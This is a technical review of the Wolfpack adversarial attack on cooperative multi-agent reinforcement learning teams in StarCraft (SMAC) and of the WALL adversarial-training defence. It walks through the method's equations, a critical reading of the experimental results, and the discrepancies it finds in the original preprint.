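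On the maps 3m and 3s_vs_3z, where there is only one helper, the Wolfpack attack differs from a single-victim attack only in the order of its targets and its choice of moment.

When there are several helpers, the attacker finds each one's harmful action separately, assuming that all the others will act as they intended. This doesn't weaken the attack against VDN or QMIX, because each agent's worst action is the one with the lowest individual value, whatever the others do. So against a QMIX team, the attacker picks the same harmful actions as EGA, which minimises individual values directly.

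With QPLEX, choosing each agent's action separately can weaken the attack. In the changed two-player game from the first section, the reward is 8 for (B, B), 2 for (A, A) and 1 for a mixture. Both agents intend to play B. Switching either one alone to A cuts the reward from 8 to 1, so an attacker that hits both agents picks A for both. The reward is then 2, whereas attacking only one agent would have cut it to 1.

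Under the definition, the victim can be any agent, including a dead one. A dead unit can't act, so the first step of such an attack would be wasted, and the attacker would go on to disrupt the helpers of a unit they can no longer help. This should be rare if attacks begin as early as they do in the illustrated battles.

Lee and colleagues also describe the attacker as a special case of Yuan and colleagues' limited policy adversary, and conclude that Yuan and colleagues' convergence guarantee also holds for teams that train under the attack. But that adversary decides using only the current state, the joint action and the remaining budget. The Wolfpack attacker must also remember when it struck and which helpers it chose, and it needs the agents' histories to choose them. Including all of this in the state should repair the argument, but Lee and colleagues do not do so.

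### Predicting who will respond

The attacker identifies the likely helpers at the time step when it hits the victim, before they respond. It calculates which agents' individual values would change most if the team took one small learning step to make up for the loss.

It begins with the drop in joint value that the attack causes:

$$\Delta Q^{tot} = Q^{tot}(s, \mathbf{a}) - Q^{tot}(s, \tilde{\mathbf{a}})$$

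Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action that the agents chose and $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$ the one that the game carries out. The two differ only in the victim's action. The attacker then adjusts the individual value of each team-mate $j$ in the direction that shrinks the drop:

$$\tilde{Q}^j = Q^j - \alpha \left. \frac{\partial \Delta Q^{tot}}{\partial Q^j} \right|_{\mathbf{a} = \tilde{\mathbf{a}}}$$

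The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the update moves the values. The update imitates how ordinary training corrects the individual values. Agents act on those values, so Lee and colleagues treat a large change in an agent's values as a sign that it would change its behaviour in response to the attack.

The calculations below differentiate only the attacked half of the drop, $Q^{tot}(s, \tilde{\mathbf{a}})$, and treat the other half as a constant. The derivative could also be read as covering both halves, since team-mate $j$ takes the same action in $\mathbf{a}$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$ and its individual value therefore appears in both. But with VDN, each half rises by exactly as much as the individual value does, so the derivative would be zero for every team-mate and the attacker could not use it to rank them. The first reading is more natural because Lee and colleagues apply the attack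 to VDN teams and their formula takes the derivative at the attacked joint action.

Write $w_j$ for the mixing weight of team-mate $j$, meaning the rate at which the attacked joint value rises with that agent's individual value. The update then becomes very simple:

$$\tilde{Q}^j(a^j) = Q^j(a^j) + \alpha w_j$$

The value of the action the team-mate has just chosen goes up by $\alpha w_j$, and the values of its other actions stay the same.

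The attacker now needs a measure of how much this changes the agent's behaviour. Comparing the agent's best action before and after would rarely reveal anything, because a small change in values usually leaves the same action on top. The attacker instead turns the values into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives action $a$ the probability

$$\text{Soft}(Q)(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(b)}}$$

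Higher values get higher probabilities, and every action gets some. The attacker compares the probabilities before the update, $P$, with those after it, $\tilde{P}$, by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, \tilde{P}) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{\tilde{P}(a)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The attacker picks the $m$ team-mates of the victim with the largest divergence as helpers, and keeps the same helpers for the remaining steps of the attack.

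### A worked example

Suppose three team-mates each have two actions, with values 1 and 0, and each has chosen the action worth 1. The softmax gives that action a probability of $e/(e+1)$, or 0.731. The team-mates differ only in their mixing weights, and the step size is 1.

| Team-mate | Mixing weight | Value of chosen action after the update | Its probability, before → after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
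| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.731 → 0.870 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.731 → 0.818 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.731 → 0.750 | 0.001 |

For team-mate 1, the sum is $0.731 \ln(0.731/0.870) + 0.269 \ln(0.269/0.130)$, which comes to $-0.127 + 0.195 = 0.068$. With $m = 2$, the attacker picks team-mates 1 and 2.

Because only one action's value changes, the divergence has a short exact form, however many actions the agent has. Let $p$ be the softmax probability of the chosen action before the update, and let $\delta = \alpha w_j$ be the amount by which its value rises. Then

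$$D_{KL} = \ln\left(1 - p + p e^{\delta}\right) - p\delta$$

For small $\delta$, the terms in $\delta$ cancel and the terms in $\delta^2$ leave

$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} (\alpha w_j)^2 \, p(1-p)$$

In the example, this approximation gives 0.080, 0.025 and 0.001. It is slightly too high for the largest weight but ranks the team-mates in the same order. Lee and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.0005 for their agents. A step of that size makes the divergences tiny, about 0.00000002 for team-mate 1, but it affects all team-mates alike, so the ranking stays the same.

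In this approximation, an agent's score depends on two factors. The first is the square of its mixing weight, so team-mate 1, with nine times the weight of team-mate 3, gets about 81 times the score. The second is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the softmax gives the chosen action a probability of one half. An agent that strongly prefers its current action scores low because raising the value of that action hardly changes its probabilities. An agent with many actions of nearly equal value also scores low, because its chosen action starts with a low probability.

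### How the mixer affects the choice

VDN adds up the individual values, so every mixing weight is 1 and the score depends only on $p$, the softmax probability of a team-mate's chosen action. If three team-mates have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.95, their scores on $p(1-p)$ are 0.09, 0.25 and about 0.05, so the attacker picks the second one first.

This ranking is the same whichever agent is the victim, except that the victim can't be its own helper. The other agents keep the same order whether the attacker hits a Marine on the left of the line or one on the right. A unit on the far side of the map can rank above the medic standing next to the victim. Against a VDN team, the rule therefore can't identify which team-mates would respond to a particular victim.

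The rule has more information to use with QMIX, whose mixing weights depend on the state and, because the mixer can be nonlinear, can also depend on the victim's action. Two small games show the effect.

The first is the game from the first section that QMIX could fit exactly. Agent 2 adds 7 points by playing B while agent 1 also plays B, but only 1 once an attacker has switched agent 1 to A. Agent 2's weight therefore falls when agent 1 fails.

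Now suppose the team gets a reward of 8 if at least one agent plays B. While agent 1 plays B, agent 2's choice makes no difference, but once the attacker switches agent 1 to A, agent 2's choice determines whether the team gets the reward. In this game, the weight rises sharply for the agent that can take over when its partner fails.

The attacker uses the weights after it has attacked the victim. A high weight is a reasonable sign that an agent could make up for the victim's failure if team-mates can replace one another. But if the task needs every agent at once, a high weight may only mean that the agent's current action matters, regardless of which other agents have failed. SMAC battles have some of both, since any Marine can shoot a given enemy, but on MMM only the Medivac can heal.

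### Predicted helpers and observed help

A "helper" in the Wolfpack attack is an agent that this calculation predicts will adjust. The attacker has not seen it help. The calculation uses the team-mates' histories up to the step when the attacker hits the victim. These don't yet contain the wrong action, so no team-mate has had a chance to react to it.

The predicted adjustment is also an odd model of help, because the update raises the value of the action that the team-mate has just chosen. Trained agents already choose the action they value most, so the update doesn't change their choice. A Marine that was shooting would become more inclined to shoot, though helping might require it to stop and step in front of the victim. So the rule finds agents whose current actions matter to the team and whose preferences a learning step would shift. Those agents may often be the ones that help, but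 the equation doesn't guarantee it.

In a simulator, a researcher could observe help directly by running the same battle twice from the same state, once with the attack on the victim and once without, and recording which team-mates act differently at the next step.

Lee and colleagues also offer some evidence from a detailed case in MMM. The attacker makes agent 8, which was about to shoot an enemy, walk forward into enemy fire instead. Lee and colleagues then compare two ways of choosing four helpers to attack.

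| Rule for choosing helpers | Agents chosen | What happens to agent 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance between the agent's observation and the victim's | 3, 4, 7, 9 | agent 10 heals it and agent 2 guards it |
| Largest KL divergence | 2, 6, 9, 10 | it gets neither, and dies |

Only agent 9 is on both lists. When the attacker uses the distance rule, agents 2 and 10 remain free and do help, so in this battle the KL rule correctly picked out two agents that protected the victim. Agents 6 and 9 were shooting at the enemies that targeted agent 8. This also protects agent 8, but we can't tell from this case whether they were responding to the attack or would have shot at those enemies anyway.

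This is a single battle, chosen as an illustration, but it shows that the rule can select agents other than those with the most similar observations. That matters on a map where the most useful helper is a flying medic. On 8m, where all the units are identical, Lee and colleagues report that the attacker chose Marines with more health left. In an undisturbed battle, these units move to the front and absorb enemy fire while weakened ones fall back, so they are plausible helpers too.

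The number of helpers, $m$, is a setting that Lee and colleagues limit so that the team has some chance of coping. They state the limit as $m < \lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$, where $n$ is the team size and the brackets mean rounding down. Their settings equal that bound on every map, so they presumably meant $\le$.

| Map | Team size | Helpers under attack | Team-mates never attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
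| 3m, 3s_vs_3z | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2s3z | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 8m | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| MMM | 10 | 4 | 5 |

Any one attack therefore leaves at least half of the victim's team-mates untouched. If the attacker ranks the team-mates badly, the real helpers can be among those left untouched, as agents 2 and 10 were under the distance rule.

### Choosing the moment

A wrong action may cost a team nothing while the two sides are still walking towards each other, and a great deal a few seconds later. The attacker therefore estimates how much damage a whole Wolfpack attack would do if it began at step $t$. It adds up the drops in joint value at each of the attack's steps:

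$$\Delta Q^{WP}_t = \sum_{l=t}^{t+t_{WP}} \Delta Q^{tot}_l$$

The drops are added together because they measure different losses. The joint value of an action is based on the agents playing their best from the next step on, so when the attacker replaces the victim's action, the new joint value already includes whatever help the team-mates have learned to give. The first drop is therefore what the team loses from the victim's mistake if it then recovers as well as it can, and the later drops are the further loss from preventing that recovery.

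Suppose a team expects 10 more points, so its joint value is 10. The attacker hits the victim, and the joint value falls to 8. At the next step the attacker hits the helpers, and it falls to 5. Two more steps of attacks on the helpers lower it to 4 and then 3.5. The drops of 2, 3, 1 and 0.5 add up to 6.5, the difference between the 10 points the team first expected and the 3.5 it still expects.

This example ignores discounting, chance and any points the team scores during the attack. In general, if the joint value is accurate, the sum is the reward expected before the attack minus both the reward collected during it and the reward still expected afterwards. Lee and colleagues do not discount the later drops, but with a discount of 0.99 this changes little over four steps.

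The sum can be high at a moment when the victim's own mistake does little harm but the loss of help does a lot. An attacker that considered only the first drop, as most single-victim attackers in effect do, would miss such a moment. But the estimate is only as accurate as the joint value, and Lin and colleagues' warning applies here: a team that trained without attacks has a poor estimate of what happens when its members misbehave.

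### Forecasting the battle

To decide whether to strike now or wait, the attacker also needs the sums for attacks that would begin later, which depend on states the game has not reached yet. Playing out each possible attack in the game would take many extra simulated steps, so Lee and colleagues use a learned forecast instead.

The forecaster is a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies language models. It reads a sequence of recent states, observations and actions from the battle and predicts the next state and the next observation of every agent. It learns from stored battles by reducing the squared difference between what it predicted and what followed. The attacker uses it as follows:

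1. Start from the current state and let the agents' policies choose a joint action.
2. Replace the actions of the agents under attack, as the Wolfpack rules require at that step.
3. Calculate the drop in joint value.
4. Predict the next state and observations, and repeat from there until the attack is over.
5. Add up the drops.

The attacker compares attacks that begin at any of the next $L = 20$ steps, counting the current one. The last begins 19 steps from now and ends 22 steps from now, after three steps against the helpers. Each prediction builds on the one before, so errors can accumulate, and the sums for distant starting points are likely to be less accurate than the sum for an attack that starts immediately.

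Running this forecast at every step of every battle is slow, so Lee and colleagues train a second transformer to predict the summed drops from the past states without predicting the states in between. The state-predicting transformer supplies its training targets. After training, the attacker needs only the second transformer during a test battle. Both networks are small, with a single layer and an input of the past 20 steps. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation as a drawback and note that another sequence model, such as a recurrent network, could replace the transformer.

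The attacker chooses when to strike before it draws the victim at random, so its forecast can't take into account which agent will be hit. The forecasting network learns by reducing squared error, so its predictions tend towards the average over the possible victims. On MMM, the attacker would strike when hitting an average unit does a lot of damage, but the draw might then fall on a Marine at the edge of the fight. Lee and colleagues also tested an attacker that picks the most damaging victim, but kept the random draw because of its effect on training.

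### From forecast to decision

The attacker does not simply wait for the step with the largest predicted sum. It turns the 20 sums into probabilities with another softmax, and starts an attack now with the probability that falls on the current step:

$$P_{t,attack} = \frac{e^{\Delta Q^{WP}_t / T}}{\sum_{l=t}^{t+L-1} e^{\Delta Q^{WP}_l / T}}$$

If the attacker does not attack, it repeats the calculation at the next step, with the window moved forward by one. The lower the temperature $T$, the more closely the attacker follows the forecast, because more of the probability falls on the best step. A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly across the steps.

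Suppose the predicted drop is 2 at one step, which is the best one to attack, and 1 at each of the other 19. The middle columns of the table show the chance of attacking at the best step once it arrives, and the chance of attacking at an ordinary step while the best one is still ahead. The last column shows the chance that the attack starts at the best step if that step is five steps away and all the others are ordinary.

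| Temperature | Attack now, at the best step | Attack now, at an ordinary step | Attack starts exactly at the best step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.00005 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.038 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.043 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the attacker almost always strikes at the best step. At 10, it nearly ignores the forecast and gives each step a probability of about 0.05. Lee and colleagues use 0.5, which makes the attacker about seven times as likely to strike at the best step as at an ordinary one. In this example, it still misses the best step about three times in four. The researchers chose 0.5 for its effect on the teams that train under the attack, so it may not be the most damaging value.

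The probabilities depend only on differences between the predicted drops. If all 20 steps look equally bad for the team, or equally harmless, the attacker strikes with a probability of 0.05 at each step, whatever the temperature. There is then about a 36% chance that it goes 20 steps without attacking, so a short battle can end before the attacker has used its budget.

The scale of the differences matters too. Doubling every reward in the game would double the predicted drops, which would have the same effect on the attacker's choices as halving the temperature. A temperature that works in SMAC may therefore be far too high or too low in a task with rewards on a different scale.

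### The access that the attack needs

In its full form, the Wolfpack attack is a white-box attack. The attacker sees the global state, including units that none of its targets can see. It knows each agent's chosen action and can replace it before the game carries it out. It can evaluate the joint value for any joint action and calculate how that value changes with each agent's individual value, which requires the mixer's parameters. The individual values require each agent's history. The attacker also needs recorded battles to train the two transformers.

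Some parts of the attack need much less information. Choosing the victim at random needs none. Against VDN and QMIX teams, the attacker can find the harmful actions from the individual values alone. With VDN it can also rank the helpers this way, because the mixing weights are all equal. An attacker that had copied the agents but not the mixer could therefore carry out everything against a VDN team except the timing. Against a QMIX team it would also lack the mixing weights, so it couldn't compute the part of the helper ranking that can depend on the victim.

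It is less clear how much access the attackers had in the tests. Lee and colleagues trained the attackers on separate random seeds, so that the teams would face attacks they had not met before. They do not specify whether such an attacker used the joint value of the team it was attacking or of another team trained in the same way. If it used another team's, the attack works with less access than its definition requires, because anyone with the game and the training method could produce a substitute.

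In either case, the attacker would still need control over the agents' actions, which may be the hardest part for an outsider to get. Lee and colleagues motivate their work mainly with accidents, such as sensor errors and lost signals, that break a team's coordination. Such accidents are not deliberately timed or aimed at a victim and then its helpers. A designer worried about them can treat the Wolfpack attack as an unusually unlucky run of faults, and the attacker's access as a way to find such runs in a simulator.

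## What the Wolfpack experiments show about hitting helpers

Lee and colleagues tested the Wolfpack attack on six SMAC maps. They compared it with an attack that picks time steps, agents and wrong actions at random, and with EGA, the single-victim attack used to train ROMANCE teams. On each map, all three had the same number of attack steps.

The undefended teams trained without an attacker, so their losses show how much harm each attack does to a team that has not prepared for it. Every win rate is an average over the last 100 test episodes of a run, and then over five runs with different random seeds. These are the results for QMIX:

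| Map | No attack | Random attack | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 99.2% | 69.6% | 66.5% | 31.0% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 99.2% | 91.4% | 72.4% | 84.4% |
| 2s3z | 98.0% | 80.4% | 54.0% | 39.8% |
| 8m | 97.6% | 69.0% | 71.2% | 11.4% |
| 1c3s5z | 99.1% | 94.8% | 83.0% | 59.2% |
| MMM | 99.2% | 66.4% | 70.6% | 10.4% |
| Mean | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |

On average, the Wolfpack attack lowered the team's win rate by 59 percentage points, about twice as much as EGA did. The drop varied a lot between maps and between runs. On 8m and MMM, the standard deviation across the five runs (13.3 and 14.3 points) was larger than the average win rate, so the team must still have won more than a fifth of its battles in at least one run on each of these maps.

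On 8m and MMM, the two maps where Wolfpack had its largest lead, EGA did slightly less damage than the random attack, though the differences are well within the spread between runs. Zhou and Liu had a similar result on 8m, where hitting a random Marine worked a little better than searching for a critical one. Wolfpack's lead over EGA on these maps may therefore be larger than its lead over a better single-victim attack would be.

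Lee and colleagues repeated the tests with the other two mixers. The table gives means over the six maps.

| Team | No attack | Random attack | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 95.6% | 77.8% | 73.8% | 44.1% |
| QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| QPLEX | 98.4% | 62.3% | 57.2% | 33.1% |

The Wolfpack attack did the most damage in all three cases. QPLEX teams did worst under it, but they also did worst under the random attack, so they seem more fragile in general, not just when an attacker goes after helpers. The rows also don't isolate the effect of a team's mixer, because each attacker trained with the same mixer as the team it attacked.

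The VDN figures probably rest on fewer runs than the five that Lee and colleagues report. A win rate over 100 episodes is a whole-number percentage, and the average of five whole numbers can't end in .5. Yet 16 of the 18 results for the undefended VDN team under attack end in .5, and all 18 results and their standard deviations are consistent with an average of two runs.

### How many actions each attack changes

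Lee and colleagues attribute the damage to coordination, since the attacker hits the agents that would have helped the victim. But on the maps with several helpers, the Wolfpack attack also changes more actions than EGA, which hits only one agent at each attack step.

The next table shows the largest number of actions each attack can change in a battle. The last two columns show the QMIX team's drop in win rate divided by that number.

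| Map | Attack steps | Changed actions, EGA | Changed actions, Wolfpack | Points lost per change, EGA | Points lost per change, Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8.2 | 17.1 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 2s3z | 8 | 8 | 14 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| 8m | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| 1c3s5z | 8 | 8 | 26 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| MMM | 8 | 8 | 26 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

These are upper limits, because a battle may end before the attacker has used its budget, and changing a dead helper's action achieves nothing.

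The number of helpers grows with team size, so the Wolfpack attacker can change about a third of the team's actions during its attack steps on every map. EGA can also change a third on the three-agent maps, but only a fifth on 2s3z, an eighth on 8m and a tenth on MMM. Even if neither attacker used any information about helpers, one would expect Wolfpack's lead to grow with team size.

On the four maps with several helpers, the team lost more points per changed action under EGA than under Wolfpack in ten of the twelve comparisons (three mixers on each map). The exceptions were QMIX on 8m and VDN on MMM. This measure is rough and understates a strong attack, because a team that already loses nine battles in ten has few wins left to lose. The harm may also grow unevenly, so that a team plays almost as well after four wrong actions but much worse after ten. Still, the figures give little support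 to the idea that the choice of helpers makes each wrong action more harmful.

Whether it is fairer to measure the attack budget in time steps or actions depends on what limits the attacker. An intruder who controls the whole team's command link for two seconds can change ten orders as easily as one, so a budget in time steps makes sense for that intruder. Lin and colleagues considered an intruder who controls only one machine. That intruder could not carry out a Wolfpack attack, since a single attack on MMM requires control of five different agents.

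The table uses the values of $m$ that Lee and colleagues list in their February 2025 preprint. These values equal a limit that $m$ should stay below under the preprint's own rule. Applying that rule would allow no helpers on the three-agent maps, which would rule out the attack there. On MMM it would allow at most three helpers, and the maximum number of changed actions would fall from 26 to 20.

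### Maps with a single helper

The fairest comparison between the Wolfpack attack and EGA is on the maps 3m and 3s_vs_3z, where both attacks can change the same number of actions. On these maps $m$ is 1, and Lee and colleagues call Wolfpack a single-agent attack in that case. The two maps give opposite results. The table shows how many more battles in 100 the team won under EGA than under Wolfpack, so a positive number means that Wolfpack did more damage.

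| Map | QMIX | VDN | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 35.5 | 34.0 | 4.2 |
| 3s_vs_3z | −12.0 | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| 2s3z | 14.2 | 15.5 | 17.3 |
| 8m | 59.8 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| 1c3s5z | 23.8 | 19.0 | 35.0 |
| MMM | 60.2 | 72.0 | 51.0 |

On 3m, Wolfpack did far more damage than EGA to the QMIX and VDN teams. The QMIX difference of 35.5 points is large compared with the standard deviations of 15.5 points under EGA and 11.8 under Wolfpack. The difference for QPLEX was small, but EGA brought that team down to 16%, so Wolfpack could not have done much more damage.

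On 3s_vs_3z, EGA did more damage to the QMIX team than Wolfpack did. The 12-point difference may be chance, because the win rate under EGA varied by 15.1 points between runs, but there is no sign of an advantage for Wolfpack. This result is also hard to reconcile with the preprint's claim that the method "consistently outperforms existing single-agent attack algorithms regardless of parameter choice".

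The way units fight on this map may explain the difference, though nobody has tested this. Stalkers shoot from a distance, while Zealots have to come close to strike. A Stalker in trouble can therefore often back away without help, in which case disrupting a helper gains the attacker little.

Averaged over the three mixers, Wolfpack's lead over EGA was about 12 points on the two maps where both attacks can change the same number of actions, and 36 points on the four where Wolfpack can change more. The number of changes can't fully explain the lead, since 1c3s5z and MMM have the same limits but Wolfpack's average lead was 26 points on 1c3s5z and 61 on MMM. MMM is the only map with a healer, which might explain the larger lead there, but the teams on 1c3s5z also coped better with random faults in two of the three cases, so they may have had more strength to spare.

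The result on 3m shows that an attack can do much more damage than EGA without changing more actions, but not that the damage came from hitting a helper. The two attacks also differ in how they choose the victim and the moment, and the Wolfpack attacker strikes four steps in a row, whereas EGA may spread its steps over the battle. A Marine that does the wrong thing for three steps in a row at the height of the fight may be enough to lose the battle, whether or not it would have helped anyone. An experiment could separate these explanations by having the attacker strike at the same four steps but hit the original victim every time.

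The preprint also gives conflicting attack budgets for these two maps. Its results table lists one Wolfpack attack (four steps) on 3m and two (eight steps) on 3s_vs_3z, but its list of settings gives eight steps for 3m and four for 3s_vs_3z. The list probably has the two numbers swapped, because the figures in the results table make the test budget half the training budget on five of the six maps. The discrepancy does not affect the comparison between Wolfpack and EGA on each map, as long as both had the same budget. But if the list is right, the attack on 3s_vs_3z had half as many steps as the one on 3m, which would help to explain why it had so little effect.

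### What the VDN teams reveal about choosing helpers

The VDN results provide a test that Lee and colleagues did not plan, because the attacker's ranking of team-mates can depend on the choice of victim in a QMIX team but not in a VDN team.

Wolfpack's lead over EGA was almost the same with VDN (29.7 points) as with QMIX (30.2 points). It should have been smaller with VDN if much of the damage came from predicting who would help a particular victim. The largest lead in the table, 72 points, came with VDN on MMM, where only one unit can heal and knowing the right helper should matter most.

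An attacker that ranks team-mates without considering the victim can still hit real helpers. On MMM the attacker disrupts four of the nine team-mates, so it will often disrupt one or two that were about to help. The VDN and QMIX teams also learned different ways of playing, and the VDN results are uncertain because there were perhaps two runs per figure. But the comparison suggests that the attack works about as well without a prediction specific to the victim.

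### Keeping the number of agents fixed

Lee and colleagues also tested altered versions of the attack on undefended QMIX teams in 8m and MMM, the two maps where the defended teams differed most. Every version hits as many agents for as many steps as the standard attack, so these tests avoid the problem with the count.

| Version | What changes | Damage compared with the standard attack |
|---|---|---|
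| Nearest agents | Helpers are the team-mates whose observations are most like the victim's | Less |
| Random steps | Attacks begin at random times | Less |
| Random agents and steps | Both the helpers and the times are random | Much less |
| Most damaging victim | The victim is the agent whose worst action lowers the joint value most | Slightly more in some cases, such as MMM |

The first of these comparisons is the best evidence that the choice of helpers matters. Both versions of the attack change the same number of actions and use the same rules to choose the victim and the moment, but the version that picks the team-mates with the largest predicted change in behaviour does more harm.

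Another possible reason for that result is that the rule tends to pick agents whose mistakes lower the joint value a lot anyway. With QMIX, a team-mate with a high mixing weight ranks high as a helper, but the joint value also falls steeply when that agent's individual value falls. If two Marines with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 each take an action that lowers their individual value by 1, the joint value falls by roughly 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, even if neither was going to help the victim. An attacker that looked for the most important agents might therefore do as well as one that looks for helpers. The nearest-agents version can't rule this out, because similarity of observations is a poor measure of an agent's importance.

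The result for random steps shows that timing contributes to the damage. It does not show whether hitting helpers adds to it, since an attack on a single victim would also benefit from well-chosen steps. The experiments do not include a version with random helpers and well-chosen steps, which would show how much the rule for choosing helpers adds over picking them at random.

The choice of victim seems to matter less. The victim accounts for only one changed action out of ten on 8m and one out of thirteen on MMM, so choosing the victim more carefully can't add much directly, although it can change which team-mates rank as helpers.

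Lee and colleagues show the size of these effects only in a bar chart whose axis runs from 50 to 100. The axis is labelled "test win rate", but this can't be right for the undefended teams, which won only about one battle in ten under the standard attack. The bars more likely show how many points of win rate the team lost. This would fit the results table, where the standard attack lowers the win rate by 86 points on 8m and 89 on MMM.

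On that reading, an axis that starts at 50 suggests that the team loses at least 50 points even when the attack hits random agents at random steps. Under EGA, it lost 26 points on 8m and 29 on MMM. An attack that neither predicts helpers nor plans its timing would then keep more than a third of Wolfpack's lead over EGA on these maps. That share would come from hitting several agents at once for three steps in a row. This is an inference from the scale of a chart, so it is less certain than the order of the four versions, which Lee and colleagues state outright.

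### A battle on 2s3z

In one illustrated battle on 2s3z, the attacker forecasts that step 6 is a critical moment. The battle is the same with or without the attack until that step. Without the attack, the QMIX team kills every enemy unit. When the attacker changes the victim's action at step 6 and the actions of two helpers at steps 7, 8 and 9, the enemy kills the whole team.

Lee and colleagues take this battle as an example of an attack that stops the team from defending itself. The disruption lasts only four steps, whereas Lin and colleagues' attacker misled its Stalker for a whole battle.

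The illustration doesn't include a version in which the attacker stops after step 6, so we can't tell whether the attack on the helpers changed the outcome. Even if it did, this could be because two more units failed at a bad moment, rather than because they were helpers. The same team won about 40% of its battles on this map under the Wolfpack attack, so defeat was not inevitable. It won only 54% under EGA, so hitting one agent at a time was already enough to make it lose nearly half of them.

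A researcher could separate these possibilities by replaying many battles from the same moment with no attack, with an attack on the victim alone, with an attack on the helpers alone, and with both. Suppose attacking the victim alone lowers the team's win rate by 10 points and attacking the helpers alone lowers it by 40. If attacking both lowers it by about 50, the helpers' own mistakes account for the extra damage. If attacking both lowers it by 80, the helpers must have been making up for the victim's failure, and the attacker gained 30 points by stopping them. Lee and colleagues did not test an attack on the helpers alone, so we can't tell from their results which case applies.

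## Training teams against the Wolfpack attack: the WALL defence

Lee and colleagues also developed a defence called Wolfpack-Adversarial Learning for MARL (WALL), where MARL stands for multi-agent reinforcement learning. WALL trains the team with the ordinary method while the Wolfpack attacker interferes.

### The training loop

WALL starts from a team that has already trained with plain QMIX for 1 million time steps, and trains it under attack for 3 million more. The training repeats this loop:

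1. Every agent chooses an action, normally the one with the highest individual value. Now and then it picks one at random, so that it keeps finding out what other actions lead to.
2. The attacker's planner, the transformer that forecasts the battle, supplies the probability of attacking now, and a random draw decides.
3. If the attack begins, the attacker changes the action of a random victim.
4. In each of the next three steps, it does the same to the predicted helpers. At all other steps, the game carries out what the agents chose.
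5. The finished battle goes into a store that holds up to 5,000 battles.
6. After each battle, the algorithm draws 32 battles from the store and updates the joint value, and with it the agents' individual values, just as in ordinary QMIX training.
7. It also updates the planner, so that the forecasts keep up with the way the team now plays.

Nothing in the loop rewards helping as such. The agents still learn it from the reward they share.

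What the team learns depends on which action the store records at an attack step. Suppose a Marine chooses to shoot and the attacker makes it walk into enemy fire. If the store records "shoot", the team learns what shooting is worth when an attacker may interfere. If it records "walk forward", the team learns what walking forward is worth in the ordinary game, and the attack affects only which situations the team practises. Lee and colleagues write the update with the joint action that the agents chose, which fits recording "shoot".

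### Why the attacker can count as part of the game

If an attacker follows a fixed rule, the team can treat its interference like any other hazard of the game. When the agents choose the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ with $k$ attack steps left, the chance of each next state is

$$\tilde{P}(s' \mid s, k, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{\tilde{\mathbf{a}}} \pi_{adv}(\tilde{\mathbf{a}} \mid s, \mathbf{a}, k) \, P(s' \mid s, \tilde{\mathbf{a}})$$

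The sum runs over every joint action $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$ that the attacker might substitute. The reward changes in the same way. The result is another Dec-POMDP with slightly different rules, so a method that learns the original game can also learn this one. Yuan and colleagues showed this for their limited policy adversary, and Lee and colleagues rely on the Yuan group's convergence result for WALL.

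That result concerns one attacker at a time. Suppose a team can fight in a tight or a wide formation, and there are two attackers, A and B. The table gives the team's expected reward.

| Formation | No attack | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Wide | 8 | 7 | 1 |

A team that trains under attacker A converges on the wide formation, the best response to A, because it gets 7 rather than 2. If the team then meets B, it gets 1, while a team that had never trained against an attacker would have got 9. Convergence therefore does not guarantee that a team will do well against attackers it has not met.

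WALL's own attacker isn't quite fixed either. It relies on the joint value and the planner, which the loop updates after each battle. Each update slightly changes the attacker, and therefore the game the team is learning. The convergence result would apply if training froze the attacker at some point and then continued, but the loop never freezes it. This is more a gap in the theory than a practical problem, since training worked on all six maps.

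*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents MARTA, a method that builds the changing attacker into the game by adding two players to the $N$ agents. A "Switcher" chooses when an agent fails and which one, and an "Adversary" makes the failing agent act either at random or to do the most harm. WALL's attacker can change its estimates as the team learns, but it always attacks one victim and then a group of helpers.

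### How the defended teams did

Lee and colleagues compared WALL with five other ways of preparing a team. One of them trains the team under the random attack, and the other four are RARL, RAP, ERNIE and ROMANCE. All began from a pretrained QMIX team and trained for the same number of steps. These are the mean win rates over the six maps:

| Training | No attack | Random attack | EGA | Wolfpack |
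|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain QMIX) | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random attack | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| RARL | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| RAP | 94.7% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| ERNIE | 99.1% | 82.7% | 76.0% | 50.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

Under the Wolfpack attack, WALL teams lost about 7 battles in 100, while the next best teams lost more than 36. WALL teams also did best under the other two attacks, which the random-attack and ROMANCE teams had trained against.

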